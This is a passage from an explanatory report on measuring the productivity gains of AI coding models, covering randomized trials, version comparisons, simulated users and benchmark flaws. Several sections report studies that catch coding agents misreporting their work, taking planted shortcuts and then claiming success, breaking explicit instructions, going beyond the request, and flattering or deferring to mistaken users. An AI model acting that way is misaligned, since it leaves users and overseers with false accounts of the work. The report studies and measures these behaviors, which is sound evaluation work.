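The tools differed more. Engineers merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI, and 11.4% more in weeks when they used Claude Code, than in weeks when they used neither. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found this surprising, because developers elsewhere generally preferred Claude Code for such work. They suggest that engineers used the tools for different tasks, or that Copilot CLI fits Microsoft's way of working better. They disclose that Microsoft owns GitHub, which makes Copilot CLI.

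Better models are an unlikely explanation, because Copilot can also run Claude models. The researchers used several versions of Opus through Copilot to prepare their paper. Usage data that record only the tool could therefore show twice the gain for one product as for another, even if both ran the same model.

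## Randomized trials of speed and output

Microsoft's engineers chose when to use Copilot CLI and when to use Claude Code. In a randomized trial, researchers make that choice at random, as companies do in an A/B test, but they measure speed or output instead of ratings.

Many of these trials compare working with AI to working without it. If a job takes 100 minutes by hand and 90 with an AI model, the model saves time, but the comparison doesn't show whether the last upgrade added to the saving. Measuring that requires a version trial, in which some participants get the old version and others get the new one. Running a separate trial of AI against no AI for each version and subtracting the results is a poor substitute, because both trials would need the same kinds of people, tasks and tools, and the difference would include the chance errors of both.

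### METR's 2025 trial

METR ran the best-known trial of AI against no AI between February and June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour to work on those projects. On average, the developers had five years' experience with their project, and the projects had over a million lines of code. The trial worked as follows:

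1. Each developer listed real issues to work on, each meant to take no more than two hours.
2. The developer forecast how long each issue would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided, issue by issue, whether the developer could use AI.
4. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, took it through the project's normal review and reported the time spent.

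When the coin flip allowed AI, developers could use any tool or none. Most used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The outcome was

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so a job that takes 119 minutes with AI and 100 without it counts as +19%. That was also the result. Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from +2% to +39%.

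The raw averages differed by 34%. Judging by forecasts the developers made before tasks were randomly assigned, the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, and the researchers' regression corrected for this. Without those forecasts, METR would have reported a slowdown almost twice as large.

The lower end of the interval is close to zero, so the trial provides only modest evidence of a slowdown, though much stronger evidence against a large speedup. It could not show whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more useful than its predecessor, because the developers chose which one to use.

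### The perception gap

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the trial measured a 19% increase, a perception gap of 39 percentage points. The 34 economists and 54 machine learning researchers whom Becker and colleagues asked for forecasts expected larger savings than the developers had, 39% and 38% respectively.

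The developers were reasonably good at judging how long a task would take. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when they used AI and 0.59 when they did not. They misjudged only the effect of AI, probably because nobody does the same task both with and without it. A developer who has finished a task with AI can only guess how long it would have taken by hand. Some also found the work less effortful with AI, and easier work can feel faster even when it takes longer.

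Developers' ratings can still show which version is better if the perception gap is the same for every version, because the error cancels out. If the gap changes, their ratings can hide an upgrade. In an invented example, a task takes 100 minutes by hand, 119 with the old version and 82 with the new one, and developers believe it takes 80 with either. They would report that the upgrade made no difference, although it saved them 37 minutes. A new version can also reply more smoothly and feel faster without saving any time. METR measured one average gap for the tools of one period, so its result doesn't show how much the gap varies from version to version.

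### Explanations and objections

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible reasons for the slowdown and found some evidence for five of them:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it on tasks where it cost them time.
- They knew their code very well, which left little for a model to add.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The models were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions.
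- The models lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project works.

A new model version could improve on the last two and perhaps handle large projects better, but it could not change how expert the developers were. The screen recordings suggest that reliability accounts for only part of the slowdown. Developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, and another 4% waiting for the model. For a task that took 119 minutes with AI, eliminating the review and cleanup would have saved about 11 minutes, leaving 108.

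Assigning tasks by coin flip keeps differences between developers from biasing the estimate, because a slow developer contributes slow tasks to both conditions. However, 16 people are too few to represent developers in general.

A more specific objection is that the developers lacked experience with the tools, since only 44% had used Cursor before. Those who had were slowed down about as much as the others, and the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. These results are somewhat reassuring, but the comparison is between about seven developers and nine, and the researchers caution against relying on such small subgroups.

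The developers knew their code well, which limits how far the 19% slowdown generalizes. AI slowed them down more on the issues they knew best, and Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and published the results the following February. According to METR (2026), the trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

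| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both follow-up intervals include zero, so neither group shows a clear speedup on its own. But the returning developers seem to have done much better with AI than in the first trial. The ratio of their time with AI to their time without it fell from 1.19 to 0.82, a 31% drop. If the two estimates are independent, the 95% interval for that drop is about 5% to 50%.

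Better models are only one possible explanation for the difference. The earlier figure covers all 16 developers, while the later one covers only the ten who came back. Between the trials, developers had also started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex and gained months of practice. METR thinks developers probably got more help from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase".

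### How missing tasks bias the estimate

METR distrusts its follow-up mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. This can distort the estimate in three ways.

First, some developers refused to take part. A developer who believes that AI triples their speed expects to lose more time by doing half of their work by hand than a skeptic does, so the trial ends up with too many skeptics. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

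Second, 30% to 50% of the developers who did take part said in METR's surveys that they held back some of their tasks. One held back issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, for fear of being randomly assigned to do them without AI.

Third, some developers dropped tasks after these were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks in that group. If people drop the most tedious tasks in the group, the remaining ones are easier, and working without AI looks faster than it is.

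The effect can be large. In an invented example, a developer has 100 tasks. Seventy take two hours each with or without AI. The other 30 take four hours each by hand and one hour with AI. The developer keeps 20 of those 30 out of the trial, leaving 80 tasks. Random assignment puts 40 in each group, including five of the tasks that suit AI. The developer then abandons three of the five that have to be done by hand.

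| | Average time with AI | Average time without AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 tasks | 1.70 hours | 2.60 hours | −35% |
| After holding back 20 | 1.88 hours | 2.25 hours | −17% |
| After abandoning 3 | 1.88 hours | 2.11 hours | −11% |

The trial would show an 11% saving for a developer who actually saves 35%, and a larger sample would make that estimate more precise without correcting the error.

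METR's view that its figures probably understate the speedup assumes that AI helps more with the tasks developers hold back. Developers in the first trial badly misjudged AI's average effect, which gives some reason to doubt that they can tell where it helps most. But they could overrate AI on every task and still know which tasks suit it best, so METR's view is reasonable. The size of the understatement is unknown. METR notes that the problem seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks.

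Agents also made time harder to record. If a developer spends ten minutes instructing an agent, then works on something else for 40 minutes while it runs, the task took either ten minutes or 50, depending on whether the agent's running time counts. Some developers also told METR that they wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other. If so, the difference in time is partly due to differences in the work they did.

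Trials that compare model versions largely avoid these problems because every participant gets AI. Developers have little reason to hold back a task when the worst outcome is being assigned the older model. They could still do so, to a lesser extent, if one version were so much better that they saved their hardest tasks for it.

### Giving access to people

METR has considered giving each developer AI for all their tasks or for none. Developers would then not need to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them would refuse to join. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial that avoided this problem by recruiting only researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents. In March 2026, Anthropic gave 400 of them access to Claude Code for two months and compared them with a control group over six months.

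The researchers with access started 14% more empirical projects but did not submit or post more papers. In the same report, social scientists who had adopted coding agents on their own, rather than through random assignment, produced more research than those who had not, and an automated grader scored their work higher. This may be because productive researchers adopt agents sooner, not because agents raise output.

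The tool may still have been useful despite the result on papers. Six months is a short time to start and finish a social science paper, so the additional projects may produce papers later. The two groups' use of AI also differed less than one might expect. Among researchers with access, 34% used AI for data cleaning and 42% for analysis, compared with 25% and 35% of the control group. A trial that offers people a tool measures the effect of the offer, which can be much smaller than the effect of using the tool.

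The same dilution weakened the Fable 5 suspension study, and it will weaken a version trial if people assigned the new model can still choose the old one.

### Fable 5 against Opus 4.6

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot trial comparing two model versions. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing AI model further training) run as fast as possible.

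To compare the groups, METR measured how long the Fable 5 users took to match the Opus 4.6 users' final result. They took about 4.4 hours of active work, a speedup of about 1.8 times (8 hours / 4.4 hours).

Gains expressed in hours are easier to compare across tasks, but they can make a small difference in results look large when progress slows toward the end. Suppose the script initially runs for 60 minutes. The Opus users cut this to 20 minutes after 4.4 hours of work and to 18 minutes after eight, while the Fable users reach 18 minutes after 4.4 hours. The speedup is 1.8 times, but an engineer who would have stopped at 4.4 hours anyway gets a script that is only two minutes faster with the better model.

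The measure also includes only the person's active time, so a model that works alone for an hour between instructions may score well even if the person waits longer for the result.

On SWE-Bench Pro, the scores Hua collected rise from 53.4% for Opus 4.6 to 80.0% for Fable 5, but the two models were practically tied in Arena's text votes. Participants' progress in making a script faster matched the benchmark much more closely than it matched the votes. That makes sense, because the task resembles a benchmark problem. It has a clear numerical goal, participants can test each attempt in minutes, and success doesn't depend on whether anyone likes the code.

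The pilot has two main limits. METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its full reports, and it used only one task. More participants would narrow the uncertainty in the result for this script, but wouldn't show whether Fable 5 is also 1.8 times as fast for designing an experiment or repairing a website. A full trial would therefore need many tasks.

### Merali's experiments with 13 models

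*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested more models on more kinds of work, though with shorter tasks. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers each did one professional task, such as revising a financial report or analyzing a marketing experiment. Merali randomly assigned each participant one of 13 AI models or none. Experienced professionals graded the results from 0 to 7. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 for a grade of 5 or higher.

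Each year of model progress was associated with about 8% less time per task. The p-value of 0.04 implies a 95% interval from roughly 0.4% to 15%, so the true figure could be trivial or quite large. The saving was 10.7% a year for analysis and writing tasks. For tasks that involved several steps with other software, it was 4.8% and not statistically significant. Participants could only exchange text with the models, so the experiment could not measure how much recent models help by operating software themselves.

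Merali also placed the people without AI at month zero on the same time scale as the models, which can confuse the benefit of having any AI with the benefit of a newer model. Suppose a task takes 25 minutes without AI and 20 minutes with a model from either month 12 or month 24. A line fitted to the logarithms of the three times would show task time falling by about 11% a year, even though the newer model is no faster than the older one. The 8% may therefore overstate the progress from one model to the next.

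For the analysis and writing tasks, Merali also had professionals grade what the models produced alone. Those grades rose by about half a point with each tenfold increase in training compute, and the best models averaged more than 6. People averaged 3.5 without AI and about 4.35 with it, and the strength of the model they used made no visible difference to their grades.

This is an unusually clear trend gap because both measures use the same tasks and the same seven-point scale, so they can be compared without standardizing. People with a weak model improved on its draft, while people with a strong model handed in worse work than the model would have produced alone.

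The pay does not easily explain this, because participants could often have earned the bonus and saved time by copying a strong model's answer. They may have failed to recognize good work, or felt that they ought to change something. They may also have given the models less information than Merali did. If Merali pasted in the complete task and a participant typed a one-line summary, the model would have had a much better chance of producing good work in Merali's runs.

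Quality did improve with better models in an earlier experiment. In Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), a paper with the same main title, 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks. For each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, translators worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. The gains were four times as large for less skilled translators.

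### How many tasks a version trial needs

The formula given earlier for ratings also works for time, if s and d refer to the logarithms of task times. Suppose s is 0.6, which means that about two-thirds of people finish a given task in between 0.55 and 1.8 times the typical time. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference, a trial needs these numbers:

| Difference between versions | Tasks per version |
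|---|---|
| 1.8 times as fast, as in METR's pilot | about 16 |
| 8% less time, as in Merali's figure for a year | about 810 |
| 2% less time, or three months at that rate | about 13,800 |

Merali's experiment had 14 groups, or about 36 people per group if they were equal in size. That is enough people to estimate a trend over several years but far too few to distinguish one model version from the next.

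### Hard assigned tasks and ordinary work

The 1.8-times speedup seems to conflict with Hua's study of pull requests, in which Fable 5's merge rate barely differed from Opus 4.8's. The two studies used different older models for comparison, but the choice of tasks probably matters more.

METR's task was hard enough for a stronger model to have an advantage, and it left plenty of room for better results. Participants also worked the full eight hours, while many people in their ordinary work would have stopped once the result was good enough. The developers in Hua's data, by contrast, chose their own work and already merged nearly all of it when using the older models.

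Even a large speed advantage on hard tasks can be difficult to detect in an ordinary week's work. Suppose a developer spends 36 hours a week on work that both versions handle equally well and four hours on hard problems. If the new version is 1.8 times as fast on the hard problems, they take 2.2 hours, and the week's work takes 38.2 hours instead of 40, a saving of about 4%. By the formula above, a trial would need roughly 2,700 ordinary tasks per version to detect this saving, compared with 16 if it used only hard tasks.

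The blog post *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the impression that Claude Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better than the smaller Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but is the model to use for difficult, complex or long tasks. A developer with few such tasks could try both models and truthfully report no difference.

Hua objects that when researchers assign the tasks, a trial cannot show whether developers get more done in their actual work. That is right, but a trial can also miss gains when developers choose their own tasks. If they list the tasks before learning which version they will get, as in METR's first two trials, they list what seems worth attempting with the models they already know. The trial is then unlikely to detect that a new version makes harder projects possible.

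If people choose tasks after learning which model version they will use, those with the better model can attempt projects they would not otherwise try, but the two groups then do different work. The group with the better model may take longer per task because it takes on more. Time is then not a fair measure, so the researchers have to judge the value of the work. METR (2026) raised the same problem in its survey, in which respondents reported larger gains in speed than in value.

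### What to randomize

Researchers also have to decide whether chance should assign a version to each task, each session or each person.

| Unit | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Each person serves as their own comparison | People can hold back or abandon tasks, and what they learn with one version carries over to the other |
| Session | A product can do it automatically for thousands of users | A long job may pass through both versions, and an unhappy user can start again in the hope of getting the other one |
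| Person | People have time to learn a version and change what they attempt | The trial needs many more people, and those with the worse version may drop out |

A trial needs far fewer people if it randomly assigns a version to each task rather than to each person. Suppose a trial aims to detect an 8% time saving, each person does 16 tasks, and times from the same person have a correlation of 0.3 after adjusting for task difficulty. Assigning versions by task would require about 70 people. Assigning them by person would require about 560, because 16 tasks by one person provide much less information than 16 tasks by different people.

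Randomly assigning tasks to model versions therefore takes fewer resources when the aim is to find out whether a version speeds up a given kind of work, but randomly assigning people is better for finding out whether it changes what they accomplish over several months. On METR's fixed task, however, each participant can use only one version, because someone who has spent eight hours speeding up a script cannot start afresh with the other model. With several tasks of similar difficulty, each participant could use one version on half of them and the other version on the rest, in random order.

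A version trial could also measure the perception gap. Researchers could give participants both models under neutral names, record how long each task took, and then ask which model had saved them more time. If people did better work in less time with the new version but rated it no higher, their complaint that it is no more useful would come from misjudging the time they saved. If the measured times also showed no gain, the complaint would be accurate for those tasks, regardless of the benchmark scores.

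## Testing the collaborative behavior that static benchmarks miss

A trial can show that people finished tasks no faster with a new version, but not which of the model's behaviors slowed them down. Users often complain about specific behaviors, such as guessing instead of asking, editing files nobody had mentioned, or reporting success while tests were still failing. Each complaint describes a tendency in how the model collaborates, and an observer can check for signs of it.

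| Disposition | Observable sign |
|---|---|
| Asking when a request is unclear | The model asks when a request has two reasonable readings, and gets on with the job when it has one |
| Following instructions | "Don't commit yet" still holds ten messages later |
| Staying within scope | Every changed file serves the request |
| Reporting failure truthfully | The final message matches the record of what ran and what failed |
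| Correcting a mistaken user | The model speaks up when the user's claim contradicts the project's documentation |
| Explaining readably | A colleague who reads only the final message can say what changed and why |

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used an AI model to search 20,574 recorded sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. In 38% of these the agent had broken an explicit instruction, in 27% it had misread what the developer wanted, in 23% it had misreported its own work, and in 10% it had gone beyond the request. An episode can fall into more than one category. Only 18% involved faulty code, though this is probably an undercount because developers often fix small bugs without comment. Even so, most objections concerned behavior that a coding benchmark doesn't grade.

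### What a pass-or-fail test leaves out

Suppose a developer writes, "Fix the login bug, but don't change the database." One agent fixes the bug and mentions a test it could not run. Another fixes the bug but also changes the database, and says all tests passed even though it ran none. If the hidden tests cover only the login page, both agents get full marks.

A single-turn test has no user to answer questions, so a model that asks one can only waste effort. The test also ends after one response, so the model has no chance to forget an earlier instruction in a later turn.

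In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) graded their benchmark's reference solutions and found that about 35% of the goals these solutions missed were about process, such as finding the cause of a bug before editing or answering the user's question. No set of code edits can show whether a model does these things. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*, studied chat logs from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 period and found that satisfaction fell as conversations grew longer and turned to correcting errors.

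### Sparse requests

Benchmark tasks also contain much more detail than users' requests. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,229 problem statements from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro with 718 opening requests from real coding sessions. The requests came from the public dataset described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). In 88% of them, the user stated the problem and little else, compared with only 7% of the benchmark problems.

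The researchers then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks in the short, casual style of real requests and kept the original tests. They ran seven models three times each on both the original and rewritten tasks.

| Model | Original tasks | Sparse requests | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | 8.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | 8.0 |
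| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | 5.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | 7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | 5.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | 4.0 |

Every model did worse, by 6.4 points on average, and MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second. The drop is well supported, but the change in rank is uncertain. Kim, Gwon and colleagues report that MiMo gained 3.7 points relative to Qwen, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 7.3. The rates in their table give a gain of only 1.5 points, and an interval of the same width around that figure would include zero.

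RealSWE also tested four of the models with one kind of information removed at a time. For bug fixes, leaving out what the program should do instead lowered scores by 8.0 points on average. Leaving out the steps to reproduce the bug or the details of the user's system made no consistent difference, and neither did casual wording. The drop makes sense because the hidden tests still check for the desired behavior, which the model now has to guess. In a real session the model could ask, but RealSWE allows no questions, so it measures how well a model guesses and gives no credit to one that would have asked.

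The models lost between 10% and 16% of their original scores, but this loss matters less when comparing versions. If an old version and its successor both lost 14%, a 10-point benchmark gain would shrink to 8.6 points, so the benchmark would overstate both versions' scores but hardly overstate the improvement between them. RealSWE did not include the leading models or two successive versions of any model, so it can't show whether newer versions handle sparse requests better.

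### Objections in real sessions

The September 2026 release of SWE-chat contains almost 18,000 sessions from developers who chose to publish their logs. Baumann and colleagues had an AI model label each user message as a correction, a rejection, a failure report or none of these. In sessions with Claude Code, users pushed back in about 46% of their messages, or 50% if interruptions are counted. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns.

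Pushback appears in nearly every other message, but the category is broad. Under the labeling instructions, a user who changes their mind ("on second thought, skip the tests") counts as correcting the agent. Tang and colleagues, whose data include an earlier release of SWE-chat, required evidence that the agent had departed from what the developer said or meant. They found about five such episodes per 100 user messages in terminal sessions. Some of the difference arises because one episode can take several messages to sort out, but the definition clearly matters a great deal.

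Pushback, interruptions and clarifying questions all stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, while new Claude models made large gains on SWE-Bench Pro. This looks like a trend gap, but users also delegated more work to the agent. The share of sessions in which it wrote practically all the committed code rose from under 20% in February to over 50%. Many new projects also joined the dataset, and pushback varies with the kind of work, reaching 74% for user interfaces. Users may also have become harder to please, as arena voters did.

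Labeling errors could hide an improvement too. The AI labels matched human judgments of whether a message was pushback 79% of the time. If errors are equally likely in both directions,

measured rate = 0.79 × true rate + 0.21 × (1 − true rate) = 0.21 + 0.58 × true rate

A true fall of 10 points would then show up as a fall of less than 6.

Tang and colleagues found a decline in their stricter measure between February 2025 and April 2026. Some of it may come from the growing share of terminal sessions, which had fewer than half as many episodes per message as sessions in code editors. Broken instructions and false reports made up a growing share of the episodes, but they did not necessarily become more frequent. In a hypothetical case where episodes fall from 12 to 8 per 100 messages while the share with broken instructions rises from 30% to 45%, the user meets 3.6 broken instructions per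 100 messages in both periods. Users may notice them more when the code itself has fewer faults.

Neither study compares models. One of the two sources Tang and colleagues used doesn't record the model, and in the other, Claude models wrote 95% of the responses. The second source could support a comparison between Claude versions, since Baumann and colleagues priced each call by the model that handled it. The comparison should follow the same developers across an upgrade, because results can differ widely between groups of developers. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the research group Transluce found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of the SWE-chat transcripts it examined and 0.1% of its own staff's transcripts.

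### Planted shortcuts and false claims

An agent that wrongly agrees with its user is hard to detect from logs, because the user sees nothing to object to. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, deliberately creates this situation. A coding agent receives a small project and a one-line instruction. In some scenarios, a shortcut makes the job look finished, and a hidden check shows whether it is. In others, the user insists on something that the project's documentation contradicts. The test then compares the agent's statements with its file changes and command log.

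Parikh tested 14 combinations of model and harness in six scenarios, three times each. Most combinations never took a shortcut and then reported the job as done, but Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's coding tool, each did so in two of 12 runs. Results varied more when the user made a false claim. Claude Code, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never accepted the claim without objecting, while Codex did in all six replies. Gemini 3.5 Flash did in three of six replies in Gemini CLI and in all six in the OpenCode harness.

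The last comparison suggests that the harness changes whether a model speaks up, but with six replies on each side, a difference that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time. Six replies with no silent compliance are also weak evidence, because a model that goes along silently 39% of the time would still produce six such replies in a row about 5% of the time. Detecting a drop from 50% to 25% between two versions with 80% power would take about 55 replies per version, preferably from many different scenarios. At Parikh's cost of about $2 for 18 runs, that is roughly $6 per version.

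The same paper includes conversational tests of several generations of models. In one, models choose between two defensible options, such as two names for a cat, and the test measures how much the user adding "right?" changes how often they endorse an option. The effect went from +4 to −28 percentage points across OpenAI's GPT models and from +7 to −32 across Claude models. In another test, users pressured the models, for instance by insisting on wrong arithmetic or begging for a backdated doctor's note. The oldest third of the models gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for models released since mid-2025.

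Newer models therefore seem better at resisting a mistaken user, an improvement that a coding benchmark would miss. The "right?" test also suggests a new annoyance. A model that ignored the tag would score zero, but a score of −32 means the model is less likely to agree when the user sounds confident, even if the user's choice is reasonable.

### How researchers simulate a user

Testing a whole conversation takes someone who can reply to whatever the model does. Hiring people for every new version is slow, so researchers often have a second AI model play the user.

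SWE-Together builds its simulated users from real sessions. Wu and colleagues started with 11,260 sessions and kept 109 whose code and goals they could reconstruct. For each one, they wrote instructions listing what the original user wanted and what prompted each later message. After each of the tested agent's turns, the simulator reads a summary and either sends a message or stays silent. The benchmark grades the final code and counts corrections, treating a mild nudge as a fifth of a correction.

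Across seven models, the share of tasks solved and the number of corrections had a correlation of −0.92. Two pairs were successive versions:

| | Tasks solved | Corrections per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 1.54 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 |

This is evidence against a divergence, since the versions that solved more tasks needed no more correction than their predecessors. But the correlation depends partly on the weakest model, MiniMax-2.7. Without it, the correlation is −0.81 and the 95% interval extends almost to zero. Some of the relationship also follows from the test's design, because a simulator that objects to unfinished work will object less to a model that finishes it.

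A later study tested whether such simulators notice good manners. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, took 89 recorded sessions and replayed each with two kinds of agent. They told one to repeat the actions that had annoyed the original user and the other to avoid them. They scored each replay as

share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) / (simulated user's messages + 1)

where the counts leave out the opening request. An agent that meets 80% of the goals after three messages, when the real user had sent five, scores 0.8 × 6/4 = 1.2. If it needs eight messages, it scores 0.53.

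The considerate agent should win these comparisons. With SWE-Together's type of simulator, it won 55.6% of them, counting ties as half, which could be due to chance. With the researchers' own simulator, which tracks what the user wants and why, it won 66.3%. When an agent left the recorded path, the SWE-Together simulator often had no suitable message. In 96% of its replays, it at least once only approved the work or told the agent to continue. Its correction counts may therefore be a much better measure of whether the code is right than of whether the agent has become easier to work with.

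### How far simulated users agree with real ones

Simulated users can sound human without replying as a particular user would have. Wu and colleagues showed four people pairs of conversations, one with a real user and one with a simulated user. The judges picked the simulated one as real 46% of the time (interval 40.5% to 51.6%). Kim, Wu and Kim set a harder test by comparing each simulated reply with what the actual user had written at that point. An AI model scored the similarity at 53 out of 100 for their simulator and 51 for SWE-Together's.

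The most thorough comparison of simulated users with real people comes from customer service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 tasks to the same AI agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators made the tasks easier by giving more information at once and complaining less. Only 1% of a GPT-4o simulator's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

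An easy simulated user does no harm to a version comparison if it flatters both versions equally. The trouble comes when the improvement lies in handling difficult users, as in this invented example:

| | Cooperative users | Vague or impatient users | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80% succeed | 50% succeed | 65% |
| New version | 80% succeed | 64% succeed | 72% |

A test with only cooperative simulators would show no gain from an upgrade that real users would notice.

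Simulators also rate conversations more generously than people do. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were higher than people's by 18% of the scale. The automatic pass-or-fail grade could not replace human ratings, because people considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations it failed. Rewriting one simulator's instructions to make it more lifelike lowered its overall similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6 on the researchers' 100-point index. Zhou, Sun and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to coding, where users have different habits and can often run the code.

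Simulated replays can still influence real choices. Kim, Wu and Kim showed 16 developers how three agents might have handled the developers' own past sessions, and 14 of the developers changed their ranking of the agents. The researchers did not check whether the new rankings held up in use.

### Task success and satisfaction in ToM-SWE

The same caution applies to the correlation of 0.74 that *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports between solving a task and satisfying the user. Squared, that correlation means success explains about 55% of the variation in satisfaction, which would leave considerable room for a model to solve more tasks without satisfying users more.

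The users in that calculation were developers simulated by GPT-5, with 15 profiles based on real sessions. GPT-5 also rated each simulated session from 1 to 5, and part of the unexplained 45% may be noise in those ratings. The correlation comes from a single agent, Claude Sonnet 4 paired with a second model that tracks the user's preferences. It describes how ratings vary between jobs with that agent, so it can't show whether a version that solves more tasks gets better ratings than its predecessor.

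The simulated users sometimes gave high ratings to failed jobs, and did so more often when the agent tracked their preferences. Zhou, Chen and colleagues read 44 of these cases and found that the users were rewarding careful investigation or clear communication. The researchers consider this a good sign, but it also means that an agent can seem more useful to a team without fixing more of its bugs.

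In the paper's separate field study with real users, seventeen developers used the preference-tracking agent for three weeks and accepted 86% of its 174 suggestions, 12% of them with changes. The study did not measure task success or overall satisfaction, so it has no real-user figure to compare with the 0.74. Real OpenHands users, by contrast, preferred Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 despite GPT-5's higher benchmark scores.

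### Which instrument detects which disposition

In the table below, "yes" means a study has measured the disposition separately. "Mixed" means the disposition can affect the result, but the result doesn't identify it as the cause. "Possible" means the instrument could measure the disposition, but no study discussed so far has used it that way. "Misleads" means the instrument has favored the opposite behavior.

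Nothing is marked "yes" for readable explanation, although early users of GPT-6.2 Astra complained about its communication. A simple test would be to give colleagues only the final messages from two versions, ask them what changed in the code, and check their answers against the actual edits.

| Instrument | Asks | Follows instructions | Stays in scope | Reports truthfully | Corrects user | Explains readably | Evidence |
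|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static benchmark | No | Mixed | Mixed | No | No | No | SWE-bench runs tests on the final code, with no user and no reading of messages |
| Expert regrading | No | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | No | Mixed | METR's maintainers rejected working code that broke conventions; Epoch AI's graders caught missing answers presented as a finding |
| Arena vote | Mixed | Mixed | No | No | Mixed | Mixed | Voters respond to length and layout, often miss false statements, and have no project for the model to change |
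| In-product rating | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Misleads | Mixed | OpenHands stars came without reasons; test users seemed to like the flattering GPT-4o update |
| Survey | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | The large surveys asked about AI tools in general |
| Usage log | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Possible | Baumann and colleagues counted questions and Tang and colleagues sorted objections; merge records alone show neither |
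| Trial | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | METR timed the cleanup of AI output but not the behavior that made it necessary |
| Behavioral test | Mixed | Mixed | Possible | Yes | Yes | Mixed | Parikh compared actions with statements; simulated users' corrections combine several causes |

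## Ruling out other explanations for a divergence

A new version can score higher and still be poorly received for reasons that have little to do with how useful the model is. The score may be inflated. The service may have been faulty, or users may have received a different model from the one tested. They may also be reacting to the change itself, or to a new price or speed. It makes sense to check these explanations in that order, because the question of why users missed an improvement arises only if the improvement was real and reached them. A shift in task mix or a ceiling effect can produce the same divergence, but the design of the comparison has to account for those.

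### Inflated scores

A score is inflated if it rises for reasons that don't help with new tasks, such as when the answers were in the model's training data. Inflation shows up as a gain on old public tasks that shrinks on tasks written after both versions' training ended.

SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case. OpenAI helped create it in 2024 by having engineers screen 1,699 SWE-bench problems and keep 500. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it and gave two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

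One reason was that the tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI took 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a detail of the code that the problem never mentioned, such as a function name. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. Because OpenAI picked problems that models often failed, the fault rate across the whole benchmark is probably lower. But the 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, so a model that could pass none of them honestly would score at most 83.6%. The record at the time was 80.9%.

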